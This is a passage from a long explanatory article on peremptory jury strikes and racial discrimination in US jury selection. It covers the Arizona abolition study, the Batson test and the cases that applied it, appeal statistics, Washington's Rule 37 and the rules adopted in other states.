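Arizona changed the rule itself when it abolished strikes in January 2022. Halper and Kashner, in a draft dated November 2024, compared criminal cases in Maricopa County, home to more than 60% of the state's population, with cases in New Mexico, which kept strikes. For each place they took the conviction rate of Hispanic defendants at jury trials and subtracted the rate for other defendants facing the same charges. Their estimate is

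(Arizona gap after − Arizona gap before) − (New Mexico gap after − New Mexico gap before)

Subtracting New Mexico's change is meant to remove anything that affected the whole region at the same time.

Hispanic defendants in Maricopa County had been about 8 percentage points more likely than others to be convicted, and became about 6 points less likely. The gap in New Mexico stayed flat. The main estimate is a drop of 13.3 points relative to New Mexico, and other versions give drops of up to 17.3. The main estimate has a standard error of 5 points, which makes it compatible with a drop of anywhere from about 3.5 to 23 points, so the direction of the change is much better established than its size.

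The drop was largest for the judges whose courtrooms had previously been worst for Hispanic defendants. Before 2022, a judge's gap in one four-year period was a good predictor of the gap in the next, but afterward it had no predictive value. This would be expected if strikes had been producing much of the difference, although grouping cases by judge also groups them by the prosecutors who usually appear before that judge and the neighborhoods the panels come from. As a check, Halper and Kashner looked at trials without a jury and found no significant change, but there were too few of these trials to rule out a large one.

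The court records do not give defendants' ethnicity, so the researchers inferred it from surnames. They counted a defendant as Hispanic if most people with that surname describe themselves as Hispanic in the census. For about 93% of defendants, the surname strongly indicates whether they are Hispanic. Mistakes in the rest would mix the two groups and probably make the measured effect smaller, so this is not the main reason for doubt.

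A more serious problem is that the mix of cases going to trial may have changed. Only 1.25% of criminal charges in Maricopa County reach a jury, and 70% end in a plea. If Hispanic defendants realized that juries had become more favorable, some with weak defenses would have risked a trial, and the true effect would be larger than the estimate. If the Hispanic defendants who went to trial after 2022 happened to have stronger defenses, the true effect would be smaller. Halper and Kashner found no significant change in how often either group went to trial or pleaded guilty. But so few charges are tried that a shift of a tenth of a percentage point, barely noticeable in the plea rate, would equal 8% of all jury trials.

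The reversal of the gap is another reason for caution. If strikes had been adding bias to otherwise equal cases, abolishing them should have brought the gap to about zero. A 6-point gap in the other direction suggests that the cases were never equal, that the estimate is partly noise, or that something else changed. The pandemic is one possible change, since it cut jury trials in 2020 more sharply in Maricopa County than in New Mexico, and the pre-reform period includes 2020.

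Halper and Kashner had no information about jurors, so they could not determine how abolition produced the change. One explanation is that the racial makeup of juries changed, which fits McMurdie and colleagues' finding that minority representation on Arizona juries rose without a surge in convictions. Another is that juries changed in ways other than race. That would also reconcile the verdict results with the finding that the two sides' strikes largely cancel out in their effect on racial makeup.

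### Why more strikes and no strikes might both help

Kostyshak and Sukhatme's study suggests that Black defendants in Florida would benefit from more strikes, and Halper and Kashner's that Hispanic defendants in Arizona benefited from having none. The studies concern different groups, counties and jury rules, but both findings could be true even in a single courthouse, because Kostyshak and Sukhatme compare defendants who drew good panels with those who drew bad ones, while Halper and Kashner compare the averages of two groups of defendants.

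In a hypothetical example with strikes, minority defendants face a 60% chance of conviction with a lucky panel and 80% with an unlucky one. If each kind of panel is equally common, their average is 70%. Suppose that without strikes the chances are 45% and 79%, for an average of 62%. If other defendants average 62% under both systems, abolishing strikes removes an 8-point gap between the groups but widens the gap between lucky and unlucky minority defendants from 20 points to 34.

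In this example, a defense lawyer with an unlucky panel would be right to want another strike, but minority defendants as a group would be better off if neither side had strikes, because the prosecution's strikes hurt them more on average than their own lawyers' strikes helped. Whether real trials work this way is unknown, because Kostyshak and Sukhatme did not observe a court without strikes, and Halper and Kashner did not measure how much verdicts varied with the panel drawn.

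Despite its problems, the Arizona study is the better guide to choosing between the two policies because the rule it studied actually changed. But it is evidence about abolition, and is of little help in predicting what would happen if a court cut strikes from six to three or took them from the prosecution alone. Lawyers with three strikes would presumably save them for the jurors they feared most, so halving the number of strikes might not halve their effect.

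Both studies also leave out most criminal cases. Defendants and prosecutors bargain based partly on what they expect a jury would do, so a change in jury selection could alter plea deals even for defendants who never go to trial. Halper and Kashner measured how often defendants pleaded guilty, but not whether the terms improved.

Neither study can show whether verdicts became more accurate, because it is not known which defendants were guilty. A smaller gap in conviction rates between Hispanic and other defendants might mean that juries convicted fewer innocent Hispanic defendants, acquitted more guilty ones, or convicted more non-Hispanic defendants.

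## The Batson test step by step, and why it rarely stops a strike

Most of the racial gaps in strike rates described so far come from trials held after 1986, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Batson v. Kentucky* barred prosecutors from striking people because of their race. Judges enforce the ban through a three-step test, but a lawyer who wants to get around it usually can.

In theory, striking jurors because of their race was unconstitutional even before *Batson*. In *Swain v. Alabama* (1965), the Court reviewed the case of a Black man whom an all-white jury had sentenced to death, in a county where no Black person had served on a jury for more than a decade. The Court ruled against him, holding that a defendant had to show that the prosecutor struck Black people "in case after case, whatever the circumstances", so that none ever served.

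Abel (2018), in *Batson's Appellate Appeal and Trial Tribulations*, explains why this burden was so heavy. A prosecutor was safe if he struck most but not all Black panel members, or if he struck them only when the defendant was Black. Strikes at the defendant's own trial did not count as proof, so the defendant needed records from many other trials. Often nobody had recorded whom the prosecutor struck, let alone each person's race. Few defendants, if any, met the burden, and the Death Penalty Information Center writes that none did in the next twenty years.

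James Kirkland Batson, a Black man, went on trial in Kentucky for burglary and receiving stolen goods. The prosecutor struck every Black person on the panel, which left an all-white jury. Batson's lawyer asked the judge to discharge the jury, but the judge refused, and the jury convicted Batson on both counts. The Supreme Court ruled in Batson's favor, holding that even one discriminatory strike violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that a defendant can prove discrimination using only what happened at his own trial. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but predicted that the new test would not end discrimination, because he thought only abolishing peremptory strikes could.

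### Step one: grounds for suspicion

The party who objects to a strike must first make a prima facie showing, that is, point to enough evidence for a judge to infer discrimination. The evidence is often a simple count. In a 2020 North Carolina case, the prosecutor struck 40% of the Black prospective jurors and none of the white ones, and the state's supreme court held that this was enough.

Courts say this showing is not meant to be difficult. But if the judge finds it insufficient, the inquiry ends and the prosecutor never has to defend the strike. *Policing Jury Discrimination in North Carolina* (Coward, 2023) reports that the state's supreme court reviewed 32 cases at this step between 1986 and 2016 and found the showing sufficient in only three. *Thirty Years of Disappointment* (Pollitt and Warren, 2016) criticizes North Carolina courts for rejecting objections based on neutral reasons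 they imagined a prosecutor might have had.

A step-one ruling can stand even when the prosecutor gives a suspicious reason for the strike. In *State v. Campbell* (2023), a North Carolina prosecutor struck a Black woman, and the trial judge ruled that nothing suggested discrimination at the time of the objection. The prosecutor then said he had struck her partly because of her involvement in Black Lives Matter. The state supreme court upheld the ruling without considering his explanation.

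### Step two: a reason that need not be a good one

If the objection passes step one, the lawyer who made the strike must give a reason other than race. The reason does not have to be persuasive or even plausible. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had struck a man for his long, unkempt hair, his mustache and his beard, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough for step two. The Court added that a judge could still reject an implausible or fantastic reason at step three, and probably would.

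Abel lists reasons lawyers have given for strikes in other cases. One prospective juror had worn a beret one day and a sequined cap the next. Another had used the word "government" twice in his answers, and a third had no outside hobbies.

In practice, a lawyer fails this step only by citing race or by saying nothing. In a 2008 North Carolina case, an appeals court reversed a conviction because the prosecutor had explained only five of the seven strikes the defense objected to. At a 1997 trial in the same state, a prosecutor said he had struck two people because they were "both black females", then gave other reasons. An appeals court still upheld the conviction because it read the law as forbidding only strikes made solely because of race, according to The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet.

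### Step three: whether the reason is genuine

The party who objected can now argue that the reason is a pretext. The judge then decides whether race, or another forbidden ground, was more likely than not a substantial part of the motive for the strike. The objecting party has the burden of proof throughout.

The best evidence of discrimination is usually a comparison with the people the lawyer kept. If a prosecutor says he struck a Black woman because her brother had been in prison, but he kept a white man whose brother had also been in prison, that is probably not the real reason. A judge may also consider the prosecutor's record in other cases, differences in how he questioned people, and whether his explanation fits what the juror said. Sometimes a weak explanation is enough to show discrimination, as in *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), where the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because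 it found the prosecutor's reason for a strike unconvincing.

Comparing a struck juror with one the lawyer kept is less useful than it sounds, because a lawyer who gives four reasons for a strike can nearly always find some difference between the two jurors. It is no use when the stated reason is that the juror avoided eye contact, since a transcript does not record where anyone was looking.

Judges can also disagree about the same claim. In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), prosecutors in Texas had struck ten of the 11 Black people who were qualified to serve, and their notes recorded jurors' race. The defendant had far more evidence than most people who make a Batson objection, and the Supreme Court found a violation. But Justice Stephen Breyer counted the judges who had considered the claim over 17 years of litigation and found that six had seen a violation and 16 had not.

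### Who can object, and to what

The original decision protected only defendants who were of the same race as the person struck. The Supreme Court soon widened it.

| Case | What it added |
|---|---|
| *Powers v. Ohio* (1991) | A defendant can object whatever his own race |
| *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete* (1991) | The ban applies in civil cases |
| *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) | The ban covers ethnicity |
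| *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992) | The ban applies to strikes by defendants |
| *J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) | The ban covers sex |

The federal rule still doesn't prohibit strikes based on traits such as age or poverty, but some lower courts have extended it to religion or sexual orientation.

Because the rule now covers both sides, prosecutors can use it to keep white people on a jury. Pollitt and Warren found only two cases between 1986 and 2016 in which North Carolina's appellate courts upheld a Batson objection after the lawyer had given reasons for the strike. In both, a Black defendant had struck white jurors. One defendant said he had struck a man for supporting the death penalty, but the trial judge rejected that reason after comparing the man's answers with those of a juror the defense had kept.

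Pollitt and Warren find the contrast with the state's other cases disturbing, but appellate deference to trial judges explains part of it. In both of these cases the trial judge had found discrimination, and the appeals court deferred to that finding. In most of the others, it deferred to a judge who had found none. On this explanation, the problem still exists but lies in the trial courts.

### Flowers v. Mississippi

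Curtis Flowers, a Black man from Winona, Mississippi, stood trial six times for a 1996 quadruple murder. District attorney Doug Evans prosecuted him every time. Higher courts threw out the first three convictions, and the next two juries could not agree. The sixth jury convicted Flowers and sentenced him to death. Over the six trials, Evans struck 41 of 42 Black prospective jurors.

The Mississippi Supreme Court rejected Flowers's claim of discrimination in 2014. The US Supreme Court told the state court to reconsider in 2016, but it rejected the claim again. In 2019 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction, seven to two. It held that the trial judge had clearly erred in finding that race was not a substantial part of the motive for striking one Black juror. Mississippi later dropped the charges.

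Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that the strikes were proper because most of the people Evans removed knew Flowers or his family, according to *Detecting Racial Bias in Jury Selection* (2021). That would be a good reason to strike someone, and in a small town it likely applies to many people of any race. But Evans did not look equally hard for such connections. Guo reports that he asked Black prospective jurors an average of 29 questions each, and the white jurors who were seated an average of one. A lawyer who closely questions only Black jurors will find reasons to strike only them. This also makes the jurors harder to compare, because nobody knows how the white jurors would have answered the same questions.

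Flowers had evidence that almost no other defendant could have, because the same man had prosecuted him before six different panels. Extreme cases like his can make ordinary ones harder to win if judges treat them as the standard. This happened to Christopher Clegg, whom a North Carolina jury convicted of armed robbery. The prosecutor defended striking a Black woman by citing a statement she had never made. He also said that she and another Black woman had poor body language and avoided eye contact. The trial judge found that the record supported neither reason but still ruled against Clegg, because he saw no evidence as glaring as in cases like Flowers.

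In 2022, after Clegg had served his sentence, the state supreme court reversed this decision by four votes to three, holding that the law does not require such evidence.

### Pitchford v. Cain

Evans also prosecuted the case that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), and Denning (2026) notes in *Case Summary* that the trial judge was the same as in *Flowers*. In 2004, Terry Pitchford and Eric Bullins, both Black teenagers, held up a grocery store outside the town of Grenada, and Bullins shot and killed the white owner. Bullins, who was 16, got 20 years in a plea deal. Pitchford, who was 18 and had also fired a gun, faced the death penalty.

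At Pitchford's trial, Evans struck four of the five Black prospective jurors. The defense objected, and the judge agreed that Evans had to explain striking so many. Evans said that one of the four had come back to court 15 minutes late and had a history of mental problems. He said that two others had brothers convicted of violent crimes, and that the fourth had no opinion on the death penalty and resembled Pitchford, as a young, unmarried father.

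The judge declared each reason race neutral and moved on to the defense's strikes. He did not ask Pitchford's lawyers to respond, and he made no finding on whether the reasons were genuine. When the lawyers raised the matter again at the end of jury selection, he told them that their points were already "clear in the record" and that there was no violation. The county was about 40% Black, but the jury that convicted Pitchford and sentenced him to death had 11 white members and one Black member.

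On appeal, Pitchford argued that Evans had kept white jurors in similar circumstances. The Mississippi Supreme Court held that he had waived this argument by not making it during jury selection. A federal district court disagreed in 2023, but a federal appeals court then sided with Mississippi. On May 28, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Pitchford by five votes to four.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the trial judge had skipped step three. Mississippi had argued that Pitchford's lawyers preserved a Batson objection but not an argument about pretext, and Kavanaugh replied that this "slices Batson way too thin". He wrote that continuing to object after a prosecutor has given reasons means arguing that those reasons are not the real ones. The majority also thought it unreasonable to blame the lawyers for stopping when the judge had told them their objection was on the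 record.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent, which three other justices joined, rested mainly on a 1996 law that limits federal review of state convictions. Under that law, a federal court can step in only if the state court's reading of the record was unreasonable, not merely different from its own. Gorsuch did not think it was unreasonable. At trial, Pitchford's lawyers had not compared any struck juror with a white juror. When they spoke up again at the end, they repeated their point about numbers. They had interrupted the judge and another lawyer on other matters, so they were willing to speak up. One of them later said that she had failed to challenge the prosecutor's reasons as pretextual.

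That last point is awkward for the majority, whose account depends on the judge having stopped lawyers who wanted to go further. But the dissent argues that Pitchford gave up his right to complain about the lack of step three, and does not show that step three took place.

According to Mississippi Public Broadcasting's *Supreme Court sides with Mississippi death row inmate in jury discrimination case*, the Court neither decided whether Evans discriminated nor ordered a new trial. Accounts that present the decision as a finding of racial discrimination therefore overstate it. The case went back to the federal appeals court, which can no longer rely on waiver. More than twenty years after the robbery, only two judges, both dissenters on the Mississippi Supreme Court, had ruled on Pitchford's comparison with white jurors, and they thought the reasons for the strikes were pretextual.

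### How often objections succeed on appeal

Nobody has a national count of Batson objections, but several researchers have counted appeals in particular states. The table combines figures from Coward, from Pollitt and Warren, and from McMurdie and colleagues.

| State | Successful Batson appeals | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Over 80 | 2010 |
| Florida | 33 | 2010 |
| Louisiana | 12 | 2010 |
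| South Carolina | 12 | 2017 |
| Mississippi | 10 | 2010 |
| Arkansas | 10 | 2010 |
| Georgia | 8 | 2010 |
| Arizona | 7 | 2021 |
| Virginia | 6 | 2017 |
| Tennessee | 0 | 2010 |
| North Carolina | 0 | 2016 |

Arizona's seven successful Batson claims were 4.4% of those raised on appeal there, which implies a total of about 160. In Tennessee, more than 100 defendants had raised claims. The North Carolina figure covers 114 published cases about jurors of color, in which the courts never found discrimination when the prosecutor had given a reason. It excludes the 2008 case in which the prosecutor gave no reason for two strikes.

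These figures do not measure how often lawyers discriminate, or even how often the test works. An objection that succeeds at trial leaves the defendant with nothing to appeal, so it never appears in the count. The threat of an objection may also deter some strikes. Lawyers usually cannot raise a point on appeal that they did not raise at trial, so they have reason to object even when the evidence is thin, which would lower the success rate. On the other hand, many discriminatory strikes never reach an appeals court, because nobody objected or because the jury acquitted.

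Appeals judges ask only whether the trial judge clearly erred, so a failed appeal does not mean the strike was fair. States are also hard to compare. Alabama's high total could mean that its judges were stricter, its prosecutors discriminated more, or more defendants appealed.

North Carolina's record is the most informative because researchers measured strikes there in the same period and found a racial gap that other characteristics did not fully explain. It is hard to believe that none of the 114 cases involved discrimination. Courts in the other states of the same federal circuit applied the same federal test, and Pollitt and Warren found at least one successful claim in each of those states.

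The state's record has changed little since. In Clegg's appeal in 2022, the state supreme court found discrimination against a juror of color for the first time. After its membership changed the next year, the court rejected at least three more claims.

### Where the reasons come from

A lawyer who needs a neutral reason can prepare one in advance. In 1995 the North Carolina Conference of District Attorneys ran a course on death penalty cases called "Top Gun II". Prosecutors received a handout titled "Batson Justifications: Articulating Juror Negatives", which listed reasons such as body language, an air of defiance and lack of eye contact. The Death Penalty Information Center describes a 2004 course in Texas that suggested striking people for watching gospel television programs.

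The Assembly reported on a case in which a prosecutor may have used the North Carolina handout. Rob Lang, who had attended the course, helped prosecute Russell Tucker, a Black man, for murder in Forsyth County in 1996. The prosecution struck every eligible Black member of the panel and 20% of the white ones. Lang said that one Black man, Thomas Smalls, had given inappropriate responses, then changed this to "middle-of-the-road responses". He also said that Smalls had poor body language and did not make eye contact. Lang struck a Black woman partly because she was not registered to vote, but accepted white people who were not registered. An all-white jury sentenced Tucker to death.

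The prosecutors' association replies that the handout only listed reasons that courts had already accepted as neutral, and that there is nothing unethical about teaching lawyers the law. Prosecutors in other fields of law do get lists of what courts have allowed. But a prosecutor who already has a reason for a strike has little use for a list of acceptable ones. As Tucker's lawyer argued, a prosecutor should be able to say what he was thinking when he made the strike. Justice Philip Berger Jr. of the state supreme court objected that nothing in the record showed Lang reading from the handout. That is true, but a lawyer who has learned the list can use it without reading from it, so its use is hard to prove from the record.

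Tucker's lawyers found the handout in 2015, in the files of another case. The state supreme court rejected his claim in December 2023. According to the UNC School of Government, the court relied on a state law limiting claims after conviction. The Assembly reported that Berger also considered the handout irrelevant because Tucker's original objection had failed at step one.

### Neutral reasons that track race

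As with challenges for cause, strikes made for genuine reasons can still remove Black people disproportionately. A prosecutor who strikes everyone with a relative who has been arrested will probably make the jury whiter, but this does not violate Batson, which prohibits only intentional discrimination.

Prosecutors violate *Batson* if they apply the same reason more strictly to Black people, as those in Evans's district seem to have done with people who had a friend or relative accused of a crime. In *Nonparametric Assessment of Racial Disparities in Prosecutorial Peremptory Strikes*, Guo, Kennedy and Ben-Michael (2025) examined 741 Black and 1,541 white people whom prosecutors there could have struck. The racial gap in strike rates varied with people's characteristics, and having such a friend or relative accounted for about 22% of this variation, more than any other characteristic.

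Prosecutors might have been influenced by things a transcript leaves out, such as mannerisms and dialect. Guo and colleagues calculated that, to explain the whole gap, these hidden differences would have to substantially change the expected strike rates of about 44% of the people in the sample. That seems unlikely, although the calculation cannot rule it out.

The study needed records from 89 trials to detect this pattern, but a defense lawyer making a Batson objection has only one trial to draw on and a few minutes to argue. If the panel includes a Black man and a white man who each have a brother in prison, and the prosecutor strikes only the Black man, the two will probably differ in some other way that the prosecutor can give as the reason.

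### What judges are reluctant to say

To uphold an objection, a judge generally has to find that a lawyer struck someone because of race and then gave a false reason to hide it. The judge may have worked with that lawyer for years and expect to see him the next morning. One federal appeals court admitted in 2010 that no judge wants to be in this position. Coward mentions a judge who upheld an objection and then felt uncomfortably that she had officially ruled that the lawyer was lying.

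Appeals judges do not have to face the lawyer, but they owe deference to the trial judge, whose reluctance to find discrimination can therefore decide the appeal too. In Clegg's case, the North Carolina Supreme Court tried to make findings of discrimination easier by treating the test as a decision about risk. If a prosecutor cannot support his reasons, the court wrote, the risk of discrimination is unacceptably high, and a judge can reach that conclusion without being certain that the prosecutor discriminated.

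Coward favors this approach because wrongly blocking a fair strike only deprives a party of something the Constitution never guaranteed, while wrongly allowing a discriminatory one violates the rights of the juror and the defendant. Prosecutors might answer that an unfounded ruling still damages a lawyer's reputation, however carefully the judge words it.

### Lawyers who believe their own reasons

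The test works best against a lawyer who knows he is discriminating and lies about it. In his Batson opinion, Marshall described a lawyer who "may lie to himself" instead. Such a prosecutor might find a Black juror "sullen" or "distant" when he would not have thought so of a white juror who behaved the same way. A judge with the same bias might then agree with him, and the objection would fail even though nobody had lied to the court.

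In the experiment by Sommers and Norton described earlier, race affected whom people struck, but they almost never mentioned it in their explanations. A judge at step two would almost always have heard a neutral reason. The reasons were true, since one of the two jurors had investigated police misconduct and the other was skeptical of statistics.

The experiment cannot show whether the participants were unaware of their bias or were hiding it, because both would produce the same answers. If lawyers are hiding their motives, a judge could expose some of them through closer questioning and access to the lawyers' notes. But if lawyers are unaware of their bias, their notes will contain the same neutral reasons, and a test for intentional discrimination will miss the bias even when everyone applies the test carefully. Several states have responded by dropping the requirement of intent.

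### The case for Batson on appeal

Almost all legal scholars regard Batson as a failure. Abel agrees that it works badly at trial, but argues that it achieves more on appeal than its critics think.

One difference is that a defendant can win more on appeal than at trial. If a trial judge upholds an objection, she returns the struck juror to the jury or, more often, starts again with a new panel, which could be worse for the defense. On appeal, almost all courts automatically overturn the conviction if they find a Batson violation. With most other constitutional errors, courts call the error harmless and let the conviction stand if the other evidence of guilt is strong enough.

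Evidence also emerges after the trial. A prosecutor's notes from jury selection are the best evidence of his reasoning, but he can usually keep them confidential during the case. In *Foster v. Chatman* (2016), the defense had asked for the notes at trial and the prosecution refused. The defense obtained them years later through a public records request. They had a "B" next to the name of every Black prospective juror, and a list of the six least acceptable jurors included all five qualified Black people. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction about thirty years after the trial.

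Abel also compared Batson with other ways to challenge racial discrimination by searching a legal database for successful claims between January 2008 and November 2017. He found 40 wins under Batson, one for an unrepresentative jury pool, one for a judge's refusal to let the defense ask jurors about racial prejudice, and no wins for discriminatory prosecution that survived further appeal. He calls the method crude. It missed some wins and counted cases that a court had only sent back for another hearing. Defendants may win more often under Batson partly because they raise it more often, since any lawyer can object to a strike without preparation. The Death Penalty Information Center has found at least 68 capital cases in which a court threw out a conviction or death sentence because of discrimination in jury selection.

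Forty wins in a decade is very few for a country that holds more than 100,000 jury trials a year, and Abel acknowledges that some readers will see the number as practically zero. His comparison shows that Batson is more useful to defendants than the alternatives, but it is less persuasive as a defense of the test because the alternatives help them so little.

The automatic remedy may also make Batson claims less likely to succeed. Abel cites the legal scholar Pamela Karlan, who argues that when judges cannot adjust a remedy, they adjust their view of whether anyone broke the rule. A judge who does not want to free or retry a plainly guilty defendant can avoid doing so by accepting a doubtful explanation for a strike.

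New evidence helps only if a court will consider it, as Tucker discovered when his lawyers found the handout. A successful appeal does nothing for the person kept off the jury, though it gives a few defendants a second trial, often after many years in prison. By then another prosecutor is usually handling the case, so the one who made the strike may never have to answer for it.

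## Stricter rules and abolition of peremptory challenges

In 2013 the Washington Supreme Court upheld a murder conviction but said that Batson was too weak to keep discrimination out of jury selection. The defendant, Kirk Saintcalle, was Black, and so was one member of the panel, Anna Tolson. The prosecution questioned her far more than anyone else, mostly about racial prejudice in the legal system. It then struck her, explaining that she had been inattentive and that a friend had recently been killed. The trial judge accepted these reasons, and the supreme court found no clear error.

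*The End of Batson* (Frampton and Osowski, 2024) describes the five years of argument that followed. The ACLU of Washington proposed a new rule, and the state's prosecutors countered with one that mostly repeated Batson. A 20-person working group failed to agree, and one of its two chairs concluded that only abolishing peremptory strikes would end discrimination. In April 2018 the court adopted General Rule 37, choosing the draft that protected jurors most.

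### Rule 37 and the strike against Anna Tolson

Under Rule 37, a party or the judge can object to a strike just by citing the rule. The lawyer who made the strike must then explain it, so the objecting party no longer has to show grounds for suspicion first. The judge must deny the strike if "an objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor" in it, even if nobody proves that the lawyer meant to discriminate. This imaginary observer knows that unconscious and institutional biases, as well as deliberate discrimination, have unfairly kept people off juries in Washington.

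The judge must also presume that a strike is invalid if the lawyer's reason is that the juror:

- has had contact with the police
- distrusts the police or thinks they engage in racial profiling
- is close to someone with a record of police stops, arrests or convictions
- lives in a high-crime neighborhood
- has a child outside marriage
- receives state benefits
- is not a native English speaker

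The court listed these reasons because they tend to remove people of color even when lawyers give them sincerely. The rule does not specify how a lawyer could overcome the presumption. A lawyer who wants to cite behavior such as body language or a lack of eye contact must also alert the judge and the other side, and someone else must confirm the behavior.

Tolson's case would probably have gone differently under this rule. Batson required Saintcalle to prove the prosecution's real motive, and he could not. Under Rule 37, Tolson's inattention would count only if someone else had confirmed it. The death of her friend is not on the list, so the prosecution could still cite it, but the judge would have to consider how the whole episode might look to the informed observer. The prosecution had removed the only Black panel member after questioning her more than anyone else. It had earlier conceded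 that her empathy for both sides might make her "representative of the perfect juror". An observer could easily see race as a factor, so the judge would have to deny the strike.

The disputed word in the test is "could". Judge Blaine Gibson, who chaired the working group and came to favor abolition, objected that asking what someone "could" think means asking what is possible, and "anything is possible", as McMurdie and colleagues quote him. On that reading, a judge might have to refuse almost every strike, even against a truly biased juror. The Washington Supreme Court had considered "would" and rejected it. In *State of Washington v. Tesfasilasye* (2022), which concerned strikes against two people of color, the court explained that "could" requires judges to block strikes with a discriminatory effect, whatever their purpose.

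### How other states adapted the rule

In 2020, California's legislature passed a similar law, section 231.7 of its Code of Civil Procedure, and courts in three other states have since adopted their own rules.

| State and year of adoption | The judge must block a strike if | Groups covered | List of suspect reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 2018 | An objective observer could view race or ethnicity as a factor | Race and ethnicity | Seven, presumed invalid |
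| California, 2020 | There is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person would view group membership as a factor | Race, ethnicity, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, national origin and religion | A longer list, presumed invalid |
| Connecticut, 2022 | To an objective observer, it "legitimately raises the appearance" that race or ethnicity was a factor | Race and ethnicity | Presumed invalid |
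| New Jersey, 2022 | A reasonable, fully informed person would find that it was based on group membership | All groups that state discrimination law protects, including people with disabilities | Presumed invalid |
| Minnesota, 2024 | Race, ethnicity or gender could reasonably be viewed as a factor | Race, ethnicity and gender | Four, which the judge must consider |

California's test requires a "substantial likelihood", which the law defines as less than "more likely than not", though the wording sounds stricter than Washington's. The law's list of suspect reasons for a strike includes a juror's clothing and underemployment. A judge who upholds an objection can seat the juror, start again with a new panel, declare a mistrial or give the objecting party extra strikes.

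Minnesota's version is the most lenient on suspect reasons. The state's appellate public defender and a minority of the advisory committee wanted judges to presume the listed reasons invalid. The Minnesota Supreme Court rejected this proposal in its *Order Promulgating Amendments to the Minnesota Rules of Criminal Procedure* (2024) because it thought the presumption would complicate jury selection and stop judges from weighing all the circumstances. The rule took effect in March 2025.

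Colorado's supreme court has been more reluctant. Its rules committee endorsed a version of Rule 37 by eight votes to four, after all 22 of the state's elected prosecutors had opposed a similar bill. In June 2025 the court sent back a rewritten draft that gave judges detailed instructions but kept the federal test. Justice Carlos Samour wrote that the court felt "duty bound to remain faithful to Batson", according to Colorado Politics (2025). Law360's *Some Colo. Justices Call For Nixing Peremptory Strikes* reports that some of the state's justices would go much further and abolish peremptory challenges.

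### What happened under the stricter rules

Washington's appeals courts reversed because of only one peremptory strike between 1995 and 2017, but because of at least eight in the first few years of Rule 37. These counts, which McMurdie and colleagues take from a 2023 article, show that defendants now have a realistic chance of winning. They do not show that prosecutors discriminated more or that courts became better at detecting discrimination, because judges no longer have to decide why a lawyer made a strike. Appeals judges also owe the trial judge less deference. They consider the matter afresh and must order a new trial if they find a violation, according to Casemine's *State v. Bell*, a commentary on a 2025 decision.

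The rule may have more effect at trial than on appeal. Some Washington lawyers report that they have become more hesitant to strike prospective jurors, but this effect is hard to count because strikes that are never attempted leave no record. The state's chief justice, Steven González, wrote in 2021 that the rule seemed to be deterring discrimination, but he still favored abolishing peremptory challenges. None of this evidence shows whether juries became more representative.

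Critics also object that judges and lawyers have to guess jurors' race from names and appearance. Prosecutors had feared that judges would apply the rule mainly against them, but judges have used it against defense lawyers too, sometimes without waiting for an objection. The opinion in the Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Hogan* (2026) calls the rule's approach "race-neutral". The rule's list of reasons is less even-handed, since it protects jurors who distrust the police but not those with police officers in the family.

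California's appeals courts had published fewer than a dozen decisions on section 231.7 by late 2024, according to the Daily Journal. Since then, the California Court of Appeal has overturned a murder conviction in *People v. Bieser* after finding that the trial judge mishandled an objection to a prosecutor's strike. In April 2026, an appeals court reversed a man's conviction for rape and sodomy, which had brought a 26-year sentence. The trial judge had not assessed whether the prosecutor's reason for the strike was one the law presumes invalid (Daily Journal's *Court finds trial judge erred in allowing peremptory challenge* (2026)). The law's procedure is complicated and easy to get wrong, so some reversals may reflect a skipped step more than an unfair strike. The legislature amended the law in October 2025 (LegiScan's *CA SB645* (2025)).

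### Why Arizona abolished strikes

Arizona's reform began as an attempt to copy Washington's. Kevin Heade, a public defender, represented a Black defendant in a case where the prosecutor struck the last Black member of the panel, partly because the juror's husband had "the same exact background" as the defendant. Both men were veterans who had worked at banks and had children from earlier marriages. The courts accepted the explanation. In January 2020, two days after the Arizona Supreme Court declined to hear the case, the local chapter of the National Lawyers Guild, which Heade chaired, asked the court to adopt a version of Washington's Rule 37. Heade told Frampton and Osowski that he had expected reform to take about a decade.

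The State Bar persuaded Heade to withdraw the petition so that a working group could write one with broader support. The group's draft went further than Washington's rule. It covered sex, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, and required judges to block a strike if "any reasonable person" could view one of these traits as a conscious or unconscious factor. One member, Judge Peter Swann, had urged the group at its first meeting to abolish strikes instead. In January 2021 he and another appeals judge, Paul McMurdie, filed a rival petition to abolish them.

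Most public comments supported the working group, and most of those about abolition opposed it. But many trial judges preferred abolition. A pandemic order had already cut strikes to two per side in ordinary felony trials, and judges in Yavapai County reported choosing some juries within an hour. Judges also disliked having to rule on lawyers' motives. The working group's objective test was meant to spare them this, but Chief Justice Robert Brutinel thought telling a prosecutor that an objective person would see racial animus was no easier than calling him a bigot.

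Politics was also a factor. Frampton and Osowski found that many people in Arizona's conservative judiciary considered the Washington model "too woke". Swann recalled that the list of protected groups kept growing as people lobbied to add their own. Brutinel complained that the draft restricted strikes against people with relatives in prison but not against people with relatives in the police.

In May 2021, new figures from Maricopa County undercut the prosecutors' argument that nobody had shown bias in Arizona. In 2019, prosecutors there had struck Black people at a rate 40% above their share of the panel and Native Americans at a rate 50% above theirs, which supported both petitions. Defense lawyers had struck white people disproportionately and Black people at a rate 57% below their share, which made abolition look more even-handed.

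The supreme court chose to abolish peremptory challenges that August, without publishing its reasons or the vote, and the change took effect on January 1, 2022. Nine Republican legislators, with strong support from prosecutors, tried to reverse it, but their bill failed in February 2022 by 28 votes to 29.

### Jury selection without strikes

A party in Arizona can now remove a juror only by getting the other side's agreement or by showing that the juror is more likely than not unable to be fair and impartial. The judge must consider everything the juror said and did during questioning.

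The court also made it easier to find evidence of bias. If a party asks, the judge must allow enough time for the lawyers to question the panel. Comments on the rules encourage broad questioning and questionnaires about the particular case, and advise judges not to "rehabilitate" doubtful jurors by pressing them to promise that they can set their opinions aside. The judge still decides how much time is enough and whether to use a questionnaire. In a 2022 survey, though, 91% of Maricopa County judges reported that they had reduced or stopped their attempts to rehabilitate jurors.

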